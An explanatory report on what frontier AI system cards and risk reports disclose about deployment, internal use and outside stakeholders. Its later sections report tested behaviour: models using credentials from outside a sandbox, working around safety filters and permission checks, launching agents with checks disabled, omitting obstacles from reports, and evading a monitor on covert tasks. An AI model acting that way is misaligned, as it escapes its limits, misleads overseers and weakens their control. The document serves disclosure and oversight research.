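# What frontier AI system cards disclose about deployment and outside stakeholders

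## What system cards, model cards and risk reports are

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes when it releases a model or product. It describes what the model can do, which risks the company found in testing and which safeguards it put in place. The cards that draw the most attention cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws define these models by a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. A model card is an older, shorter type of document that covers one model. A risk report is a newer type, in which a developer assesses the risks from its models taken together, at regular intervals rather than at each release.

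| | Model card | System card | Risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The model's developer, from a research group to a large company | The company that releases the model or product | The company, about its own activities |
| When it appears | With the model | At release | Every three to six months, in Anthropic's case |
| What it covers | Intended uses, test results and limits | Capabilities, risks and safeguards | All public models and some internal ones, with the safeguards around them |
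| Who reads it | Engineers and organisations choosing a model | Business customers, safety researchers, journalists, regulators | Safety researchers, outside reviewers, the company's own board |

Companies do not use the names consistently, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta issued system cards, while Google mostly issued model cards for its Gemini models and Microsoft put similar material into "Transparency Notes".

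### From model cards to system cards

The model card goes back to Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper by nine authors, eight of them at Google. Organisations were then using machine learning in hiring, health care and policing without any standard record of how well a given model worked, or for whom. Often the errors came to light only once a model was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and went on to show with collaborators that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model should come with a record of one to two pages, in nine sections:

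1. Model details: who developed the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send questions.
2. Intended use: the uses and users that the developer had in mind, and the uses that fall out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments and environments across which performance may vary.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance and the thresholds for decisions.
5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the test results, and why the developer chose them.
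6. Training data: the same for training, where the developer can provide it.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each group, and for combinations of groups.
8. Ethical considerations: for instance sensitive data and foreseen risks, in the summary that *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) gives.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

The second section of Mitchell and colleagues' model card already covered users, with prompts for primary intended uses, primary intended users, and out-of-scope uses. Under "users" a developer might write that the model was for hobbyists or for large businesses. Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope entry on warning labels for food and toys, and one of their examples is a warning against using a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026)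 keeps all three prompts and adds the users' expected level of expertise.

The "intended use" entry records what a developer had in mind while building the model. It doesn't set rules for who may use the model or report who does. The entry works well for a plant classifier, but an honest entry for a general-purpose model that writes code, drafts contracts and answers medical questions would have to include almost any use. *Building Trust* (2024), an earlier paper from the group behind *Blueprints of Trust*, notes that the field covers who uses a model and for what, but not how. Mitchell and colleagues also said in the original proposal that the model details section should not compel anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques, so developers can leave these out.

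A model card also leaves out most of what a customer encounters. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat and so have a commercial interest in the tools around models, repeat a common comparison of a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. In an AI product, those other parts are the interface, the connections to other software, the filters and the monitoring. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with making the system card a formal concept, on the argument that risk arises along the whole path from data to model to product. Meta's cards, which began to appear in 2022, explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see; the researchers counted 22. OpenAI adopted the term for the document it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. That card covered both changes to the model itself and the measures around it,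 such as usage policies and monitoring, and frontier developers have since followed this form.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows why the distinction matters. When a person chose GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app, a router (software that sorts requests) sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before it answers. A customer would learn little about the product's answers from test results for one of those models, because the answers also depend on the router.

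Conversely, one model can become two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 is available for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A model card in the 2018 sense could cover both in one entry, but anyone who wants to know what a member of the public can get the model to do needs to distinguish them.

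### The periodic risk report

System cards are limited by their timing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 presents pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests run before customers had the model. A document about one release also has no obvious place to discuss the combined risk of a company's models, or models that the company uses but never sells.

Anthropic's risk reports grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Several one-off reports preceded the regular one. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report on its safeguards, which it later called a "proto-Risk Report". Anthropic's *2025 pilot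 risk report* (2025) argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic made a similar case for one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) explained that it did so because it was finding it harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and because the judgement had become more subjective than it liked.

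Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made these occasional papers a standing commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says they are meant to give detailed information on the safety of the company's models at the time of publication. A risk report should explain how capabilities, threat models (specific ways a model might cause harm) and safeguards fit together, and should assess the overall level of risk. It should also explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, adds the political aim of encouraging better policy by publicising the gaps between the company's own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry.

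The first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed immediately. It says it differs from the company's system cards mainly in scope, because it assesses "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models that run only inside the company. It covers four risks: sabotage by AI models, automated research and development, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Anthropic rated each risk as low or very low. The report deliberately covers only catastrophic risks, and the company leaves other harms to its usage policy and other research.

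The publishing schedule has since become more exact. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, still requires a report every three to six months. Each report now has a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and covers every model that was publicly available on that date. It also covers any internal model that the company determines could pose risks well beyond those of models in an earlier report, either from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) or from automated research. Between reports, Anthropic commits to publishing a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It also commits to publishing one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of either kind.

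The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), ran to 186 pages. Its coverage date was 15 July, so Anthropic used the full 30 days it had to publish. Because the report was not limited to released models, it disclosed "Model 2", a system more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic has no plans to release.

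In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote that he had doubted the value of the exercise but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to. He added the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. The condition is fair, since Anthropic drafts the report and decides what to remove from the public version. The company lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, and gives the organisations it works with as an example of a sensitive detail. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on automated research and concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

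### Terms for use and for outsiders

*Deployment scope* means who may use a model, through which routes, for which purposes and under which safeguards, including use inside the developer. For example, a company might let any adult use its model in a phone app that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, and let a few vetted laboratories use it without the block. The app is one *release route*, or channel to users. Others are the API (the interface through which other firms' software sends requests to the model), a partner's cloud platform, and downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Internal deployment* is use by the developer itself. It can begin before outsiders have access, as it did when Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 among its own staff first.

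*Deployment footprint* means the actual use of a model by outside organisations: the products, customers, sectors, countries and volume. If a hospital uses the model to draft discharge letters, both the hospital and the firm that built the letter-writing software are part of the footprint. The firm is a *downstream developer*, an organisation that builds a product or service on another company's model. A developer sets the scope and can state it on the day of release, but the footprint grows afterwards. The developer may see only part of it, especially when customers use the model through another company's platform or run downloaded weights on their own machines.

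An *external stakeholder* is any person or body outside the developer that tests, buys or regulates a model or is affected by it. The patient who receives the discharge letter is one, even if she has never used a chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues listed affected individuals among the readers of a model card and hoped they could use it to pursue remedies.

An *institutional response* is an act by a government, regulator, customer or other body in reaction to a model, such as an inquiry, a restriction or a defensive measure. One example is a school blocking a chatbot on its network. Another is a follow-up letter in which the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asks Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in its test environments before 23 July 2026.

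Not all of this information has to be public. A *disclosure tier* is the audience for a piece of information, which can be the public, downstream developers, an auditor or a regulator. For example, a company might tell a regulator which hospitals it supplies but tell the public only how many. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the *Transparency Index*) is a common measure of what AI companies make public. It scores them on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure.

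All this matters for safety because risk depends on who uses a model and under which safeguards, as well as on what the model can do. Anthropic considers serious harm from sabotage very unlikely if people always review a model's work and the model cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks. It considers such harm highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with little oversight, though the risk also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. The August report contained an example of safeguards that covered only some users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how, for eleven months from May 2025, the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons did not run on exchanges with contractors. Testing the model's knowledge of biology would not have revealed this gap. In February,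 Anthropic admitted that it knew less about outsiders' use of Claude Opus 4.6 than about its own, although it expected the users to include major governments and other frontier developers.

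## What current documents report and what they leave out

In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI companies replaced many of their newest models within weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the company's latest release, dated 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed eight days later and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced that company's newest model on 28 October in *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), calling it Google's strongest yet. Its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, had been widely available for only two weeks, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*.

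Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic still recommends Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, for everyday coding and office work. The model's September system card is therefore still relevant, since many customers are likely to choose it.

### How the cards divide their space

The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, gives a rough idea of what a current card covers. About 28 pages deal with monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehaviour, for instance by reading its written reasoning. About 23 more deal with alignment. The section on internal deployment, which describes how OpenAI's own staff use the model, takes up less than a page, since it and the next section both begin on page 7.

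Page counts are a crude measure, since a company can list its cloud partners in one line. Internal deployment takes more space to describe, because a full account would cover which teams use the model, what it may change without approval and who monitors it. OpenAI evidently has some of the relevant data, since five pages of the same card describe an attempt to forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding tool.

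The GPT-6.2 card again has a section on internal deployment. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* summarises it in a couple of sentences, saying that OpenAI has been using the models internally under controls similar to those for outside users. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, before widening internal use in Codex, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These descriptions cover safeguards, but not how many staff use the model or how much of the company's research depends on it.

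Test results are much more detailed. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and V8, its JavaScript engine. It ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

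The companies also publish results that make their products look worse. OpenAI disclosed that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when they reported on their work. In early tests, they were also easier to persuade to break their rules. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card reports that the model, when tested as an agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies for customers. A general reluctance to publish bad news is therefore a poor explanation for how little the cards contain about deployment.

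Timing explains some of these omissions, since deployment expands after release. But a card can state the release routes, the partner clouds, the outside testers and the extent of internal use, because the developer knows all of these by release day. It could also report how customers used the previous model. Anthropic already reports one comparison with a previous model. In early testing across its apps, it measured about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

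### Ten questions about deployment and outsiders

The table covers ten questions for each of three recent releases and Anthropic's August risk report. The answers draw on the cards, the launch announcements and published accounts of them. "Yes" means the company has answered the question, and "partly" means there is evidence of only part of an answer. A dash means there is no confirmed answer. This is a weaker claim than "no", which would require confirming that no answer appears anywhere in the card or related posts.

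| Question | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Gemini 4 Carbon | Anthropic risk report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release routes | Yes: Claude platforms and partner clouds | Yes: ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Partly: groups of users, from developers to consumers | – |
| Access limits | Yes: Fable for all users, Mythos by application | Yes: subscription plans and tighter limits on cybersecurity help | Yes: selected security experts, then partners, then general release | Partly: no plans to release Model 2 |
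| Partner clouds | Yes: Amazon, Google and Microsoft | – | – | – |
| Customers or sectors | Partly: Mozilla; cybersecurity and life sciences | – | Partly: some security partners | – |
| Usage volume | – | – | – | – |
| Government use | – | – | – | – |
| Internal deployment | Partly: examples of engineering work | Yes: a section of the card | Partly: examples of engineering work | Yes: includes models used only inside Anthropic |
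| Named outside testers | Yes: UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR | Yes: Irregular | Partly: a voluntary US testing process | – |
| Incidents or institutional responses | – | – | – | Yes: incidents in cybersecurity evaluations; missing filters for contractors |
| Date of last revision | Partly: release date | Yes: publication date and a change log | Partly: announcement dates | Yes: publication and coverage dates |

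The table doesn't rate Meta's Muse Wonder or xAI's Grok 4.7, but their absence isn't evidence of how much either company discloses. Muse Wonder scored 50 and Grok 4.7 scored 34 on a composite of nine benchmarks that Hindustan Times cites, compared with 59 for Carbon.

Companies are clearest about access, probably because customers need that information before they buy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* names the products that include the models and has a section on pricing and availability. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) lists developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers as the groups with access from 10 November.

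Information about customers is more selective. Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer who praised Mythos 5.2 for finding flaws in the Firefox browser and said Mozilla had worked with Anthropic all year. It also relays Anthropic's statement that an unnamed security firm found the model caught bugs that every other frontier model the firm tried had missed. Each testimonial is evidence that one organisation uses the model for one purpose, but it reveals little about other customers, because a company chooses its testimonials. Google has 650 partners in Fairwind, its cybersecurity defence programme, including Accenture, CrowdStrike, Snowflake and Wiz, but that number doesn't show how many organisations use Carbon, or in which industries.

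None of the four columns has a confirmed figure for usage volume. Such a figure would help readers interpret Anthropic's 55% fall in blocked requests, which could be from 20 blocks per thousand requests to 9, or from 2 per thousand to 0.9. A customer whose legitimate work keeps triggering the filters would find these two cases very different. An outside researcher would also need the total number of requests to estimate how many harmful ones get past a filter with a known error rate.

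Government testing of a model does not show whether a ministry uses it to draft letters or a military command uses it to plan operations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* reports that Google takes part in a voluntary process of pre-release testing with the US authorities. The closest available information on government use is still Anthropic's expectation, in February, that major governments would be among its users.

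A reader may need a second document to understand a system card's statement about incidents. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which it discussed in the August risk report. The Opus 5.5 card repeats the "low" rating and refers to the same report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a section-by-section reading of the next card, has the heading "Alignment Risk Update as a Delta", a delta being the difference from an earlier assessment. This arrangement avoids repeating a long argument in every card, but a person who reads only the newest card misses the events behind the rating.

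A system card's last revision date matters when the model changes after release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a further addendum for Luna dated 29 October, and an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers GPT-6.1 Terra. A customer who saved the original card in September could therefore have an incomplete record by November. A change log like the one in the GPT-6.2 card helps if it states what changed as well as when.

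### What companies publish elsewhere

Information missing from a card may still be public. Companies put prices and access routes in launch posts, and outside testers sometimes publish their own results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* draws on a blog post by UK AISI, which spent five months building a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. UK AISI warned that its results were a lower limit on what the models could do. A reader who relied on OpenAI for news of outside testing could miss the tester's account and its caveats.

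Financial filings are another possible source. Anthropic's *Announcements* records that the company filed an S-1, the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and began presenting the offering to investors on 10 November. An S-1 has to describe the business and its main risks, and a company that misleads investors in one can face legal claims. It may therefore be a better source than a system card for facts about customers and revenue. But because an S-1 is written for investors, it can describe sales to an industry without explaining which model the customers use or which safeguards apply.

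Spreading these facts across several documents lets a company correct a price on a web page without reissuing a safety document, and lets testers report results without the developer's editing. It also makes the facts harder for people outside the company to piece together. A hospital's procurement officer might have to compare a system card, two addenda, a launch post and a cloud provider's documentation to learn which version she is buying and which filters come with it. Some of those pages may also change without a public record of the earlier text.

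### The 2025 Transparency Index

The Transparency Index measures disclosure across many more subjects, and it includes Meta and xAI. For the third edition, published in December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 questions about the resources behind each company's main model, the model itself and what happens after release. Each "yes" earns one point. The mean score was about 41, down from 58 in the 2024 edition.

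Two scorers judged each answer and agreed 89.4% of the time. If both had answered "yes" at random to 41% of the questions, they would have agreed on about 52% of them by chance (0.41² + 0.59²). The actual agreement is about 78% of the way from that level to perfect agreement, which is good for judgements of this kind. But the scorers initially differed on about one question in ten, so a two-point gap between companies means little.

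| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 41 in the 2025 edition, mostly because the two editions cover different companies. Five developers that averaged about 63 in 2024 are missing from the 2025 edition, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22. For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49.

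Wan and colleagues also added questions on how companies acquire data, on usage data and on monitoring, and they made the criteria stricter. A company that published the same kinds of information in both years could therefore lose points, so the remaining fall of six points is weak evidence that the nine companies became more secretive. Meta's loss of 29 points and Mistral's loss of 37 are harder to attribute to these changes alone, since IBM gained 31 under the same rules.

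Comparisons within the 2025 edition are safer, because every company faced the same questions. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can answer nearly all of them and stay in business. But IBM doesn't compete at the frontier as OpenAI or Anthropic does, and may have less to lose by describing its methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to lead.

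Besides use and impact after release, the largest gaps were in training data and computing power. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released model weights, but all three scored below the mean. Anyone can download and test such a model, but they can't tell from the weights which books were in the training data or how much electricity the training used.

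The Index gives a point for disclosing a fact, whether the fact is reassuring or alarming, so a high score isn't a safety rating. It also weights its questions equally, so describing a licence counts as much as describing a serious risk.

### Counting the contents of model cards

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) addresses the weighting problem. It first examines the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The documents used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. A procurement officer who searched every card for "intended use" would miss much of what developers wrote about it.

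Mamirov and colleagues then built a scoring scheme with eight sections and 23 subsections, based partly on the Transparency Index and partly on the EU's AI Act. Safety evaluation accounts for 25% of the score and critical risk for another 20%. They used language models to collect the public documents for 50 AI models and judge how complete they were, for less than $3 in total. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Developers lost the most points for missing information on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety.

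The Atlas result for xAI contrasts sharply with the Transparency Index, which gave the company 14 out of 100 in the same month. The two studies asked different questions, so a company can earn a high mark in the Atlas by publishing a card with many safety tests, yet do badly in the Index because it discloses almost nothing about its data, computing power or users. People scored the Index, while language models scored the Atlas. Automated scoring is cheap enough to repeat whenever a card changes, but a language model may give credit for a heading with little under it. Readers need to know which questions each study asked before they treat its score as a measure of transparency.

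*What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with a much larger sample, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often neglected those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with more downloads. If the effect is real, developers have a commercial reason to document their models. Most of the cards in the study came from small teams and describe models far from the frontier, so it is a better guide to general habits than to the practice of OpenAI or Google.

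A current card from Anthropic or OpenAI describes safety tests in far more detail than the typical card on Hugging Face. The frontier companies have done less to extend the original model card's section on uses and users, and their cards give only fragmentary answers to the ten questions above.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

In 2025, the more basic complaint was that developers published some cards late or not at all, so people were using the models without the developer's account of the risks. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and its model card is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

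OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Google said its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was delayed because the release was experimental. Both arguments have some merit, since a developer that had to write a 100-page document for every small update might release fewer fixes, and a limited trial can uncover problems that belong in the final card. But both let the developer decide when the duty to document begins, and an "experimental" model that millions of people can open in an app poses much the same risks as a finished one.

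The record since then is better, at least for releases with known dates. OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra card 3 September 2026 and its GPT-6.2 card 17 November, and Infobae was reporting findings from the GPT-6.2 card the next day. Mowshowitz published his reading of the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card two days after Anthropic released the models. OpenAI has also moved away from its position on GPT-4.1. It now issues addenda for variants such as GPT-6.1 Terra, and even a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

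A staged release makes it harder to say whether a card is on time. Google gave selected security experts access to Carbon in the week of its announcement and opened it to the public 13 days later. A card published with the public release would be on time for ordinary customers, but the experts would already have used the model without one. Publishing the card when the experts got access would solve this, but Google was still assessing its safeguards against misuse at that point, so the card would need to be revised for the public.

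## Who can use the model, from internal use to general release

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. By then, its staff had been using the model for six weeks, and some partner companies had been using it for several weeks. The April announcement gave only selected organisations access. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Mythos 5 went first to selected partners, while Fable 5 was available through paid subscriptions and the API.

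The users and the safeguards change at each stage, so a claim that the risk is low can be true at one stage and false at the next. Readers can check such a claim only if the developer says which users and safeguards it covers.

| Stage | Who has access | Usual safeguards and monitoring | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Staff, and AI agents working for them | Logs, automated monitoring and code review, often with fewer filters | The model's tasks and permissions, and how much of its use the company monitors |
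| Contractors | People hired through vendors to rate or test the model | Vetting by the vendor, and filters if they are on | Whether filters and logging run on this route |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has chosen or vetted | Contracts, with some filters relaxed | The date of first access, the selection criteria and the relaxed filters |
| Partner clouds | Customers of a cloud provider | The developer's filters and the provider's own controls | Which filters run there, and who keeps the logs |
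| General availability | Anyone who signs up or pays | The full set of filters, and account bans | Which version the developer tested, and what happens to a blocked request |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Mainly what training has built into the model | Test results without filters, and after someone has retrained the model |

### Use inside the developer

Staff can often do more with a model than customers can. For the most capable systems, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products. It also recommends guarding against misuse by insiders, including the chief executive.

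The model may have wide permissions of its own. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn about models that help build their successors. If such a model had bad aims, or an attacker controlled it, it could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the next model's training data.

Anthropic uses several layers of monitoring against this. The contents list of its February risk report includes informal monitoring by staff during ordinary work, automated checks on the use of Claude Code (its coding tool), checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring.

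The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives some evidence on how well automated monitoring works, using LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can complete a covert task without a monitor detecting it. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time in both settings against Claude Opus 4.6, the monitor in use at the time of its risk assessment. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when the company deployed it. The result with thinking on supports this, but with thinking off, Mythos 5.1's success rate was almost one and a half times Mythos Preview's, despite the stronger monitor.

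Anthropic also found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or broken permission checks during internal use. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's individual outputs), and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The percentage is hard to interpret without the total number of monitored completions, and it excludes any unmonitored internal use.

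Some models stay in internal use. Anthropic's Model 2 scores about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, and The Next Web reports that it has not had the full set of pre-deployment tests. Mowshowitz estimates that 1.5 points represents only about a month of progress. But he suspects the index understates the model's abilities, because Anthropic built it for internal work and it did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. A general score may therefore be a poor measure of what a model can do for its developer.

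### A proposal for reporting internal use

Charnock and colleagues, four researchers at MATS Research in Berkeley, wrote a list of questions that developers could answer about internal use. They define an internally deployed model, unusually, as one that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include writing training code, generating training data and testing other models.

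Two earlier papers, *AI behind closed doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) and *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), instead define internal deployment by access, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Mythos 5.1 stopped being an internal deployment under this definition when its first customer got access, even if its work and permissions inside Anthropic stayed the same. It remains one under Charnock and colleagues' definition as long as it does privileged work. A model kept in-house and used only to draft marketing copy would count under the access definition but not under Charnock and colleagues'.

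Charnock and colleagues prefer the term "unreleased models" for systems that only the developer can use. They accept that these models pose distinct risks, since outsiders find it especially hard to judge what one could do if stolen. A definition based on access helps identify models that no customer or independent researcher can try. But a report limited to those models could omit most of the AI work inside a company that releases its best systems quickly.

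Charnock and colleagues write that both earlier papers, one by Stix and colleagues and one by Kwon and Casper, call for regular reporting on internal models. Stix and colleagues also propose outside evaluations or oversight bodies, and Kwon and Casper propose incident reports. Charnock and colleagues add specific questions in four categories.

| Category | Sample questions | Risk to the developer | Proposed answer |
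|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is the internal model related to released ones? How does it score on tests relevant to automating AI research? What share of internal computing does it use? | Competitors learn about research strategy and may speed up their own | Tell auditors first and publish later; publish summary figures for computing |
| Usage | What tasks does the model do? Does it work unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Competitors learn about working methods; high autonomy attracts scrutiny | Publish broad summaries and give details to trusted outsiders |
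| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place? Has the developer tested whether the model can fool it? | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn about weaknesses | Publish the training approach; share details of filters and monitors through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses are prohibited? How many employees have access, and how senior are they? What happens when the model behaves worryingly? | Weak internal processes become public | Use confidential outside reviews |

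A developer could publish how it trains a model to behave well and share descriptions of its safety filters only with auditors. Describing a filter might help someone defeat it, but describing the training generally won't. METR's review of Anthropic's February report shows that this arrangement can work. METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. The public still can't check the five passages, but it can read METR's conclusions.

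Summary figures are harder to get right. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's survey of its technical staff as evidence that companies can publish them. The staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. METR, in a statement printed in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, suspects that they overestimated the gain, and Anthropic put the effect on the overall pace of progress below twofold. A rival that saw only the fourfold figure might conclude that it was falling far behind and cut corners to catch up, which is the race that Charnock and colleagues want to avoid. Publishing the method and the lower estimate next to the fourfold figure would reduce that risk.

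The hardest objection to the proposal concerns reputation. Charnock and colleagues concede that even with confidential reporting, a regulator could find a company's practices inadequate. They reply that a developer benefits from finding problems before they become serious incidents or lead to enforcement. That is plausible for a fault that could harm the company itself, but less so for a practice that saves it money and puts the risk on others. They also acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, and that a company might cite a competitor's weaker governance to justify its own.

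For companies unwilling to answer everything, the researchers suggest four priorities:

- The worrying behaviours that the developer monitors, and its planned response to each.
- The main differences in capability between internal and public models.
- The safety measures around internal models.
- The share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these would be especially informative at Anthropic, where, according to The Next Web, Claude now writes a large majority of the code that goes into production. Two companies could have the same share of AI-written code but very different risks if an expert reads every change to the training process at one and only a small sample at the other. Charnock and colleagues expect the figure to take little effort to produce, but say it may belong in private summaries to regulators because it could reveal gaps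 in oversight.

They recommend a separate report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. A system card tied to a release could omit research that did not contribute to the released model. California already requires quarterly summaries of internal risk, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of internal use, but neither specifies these questions.

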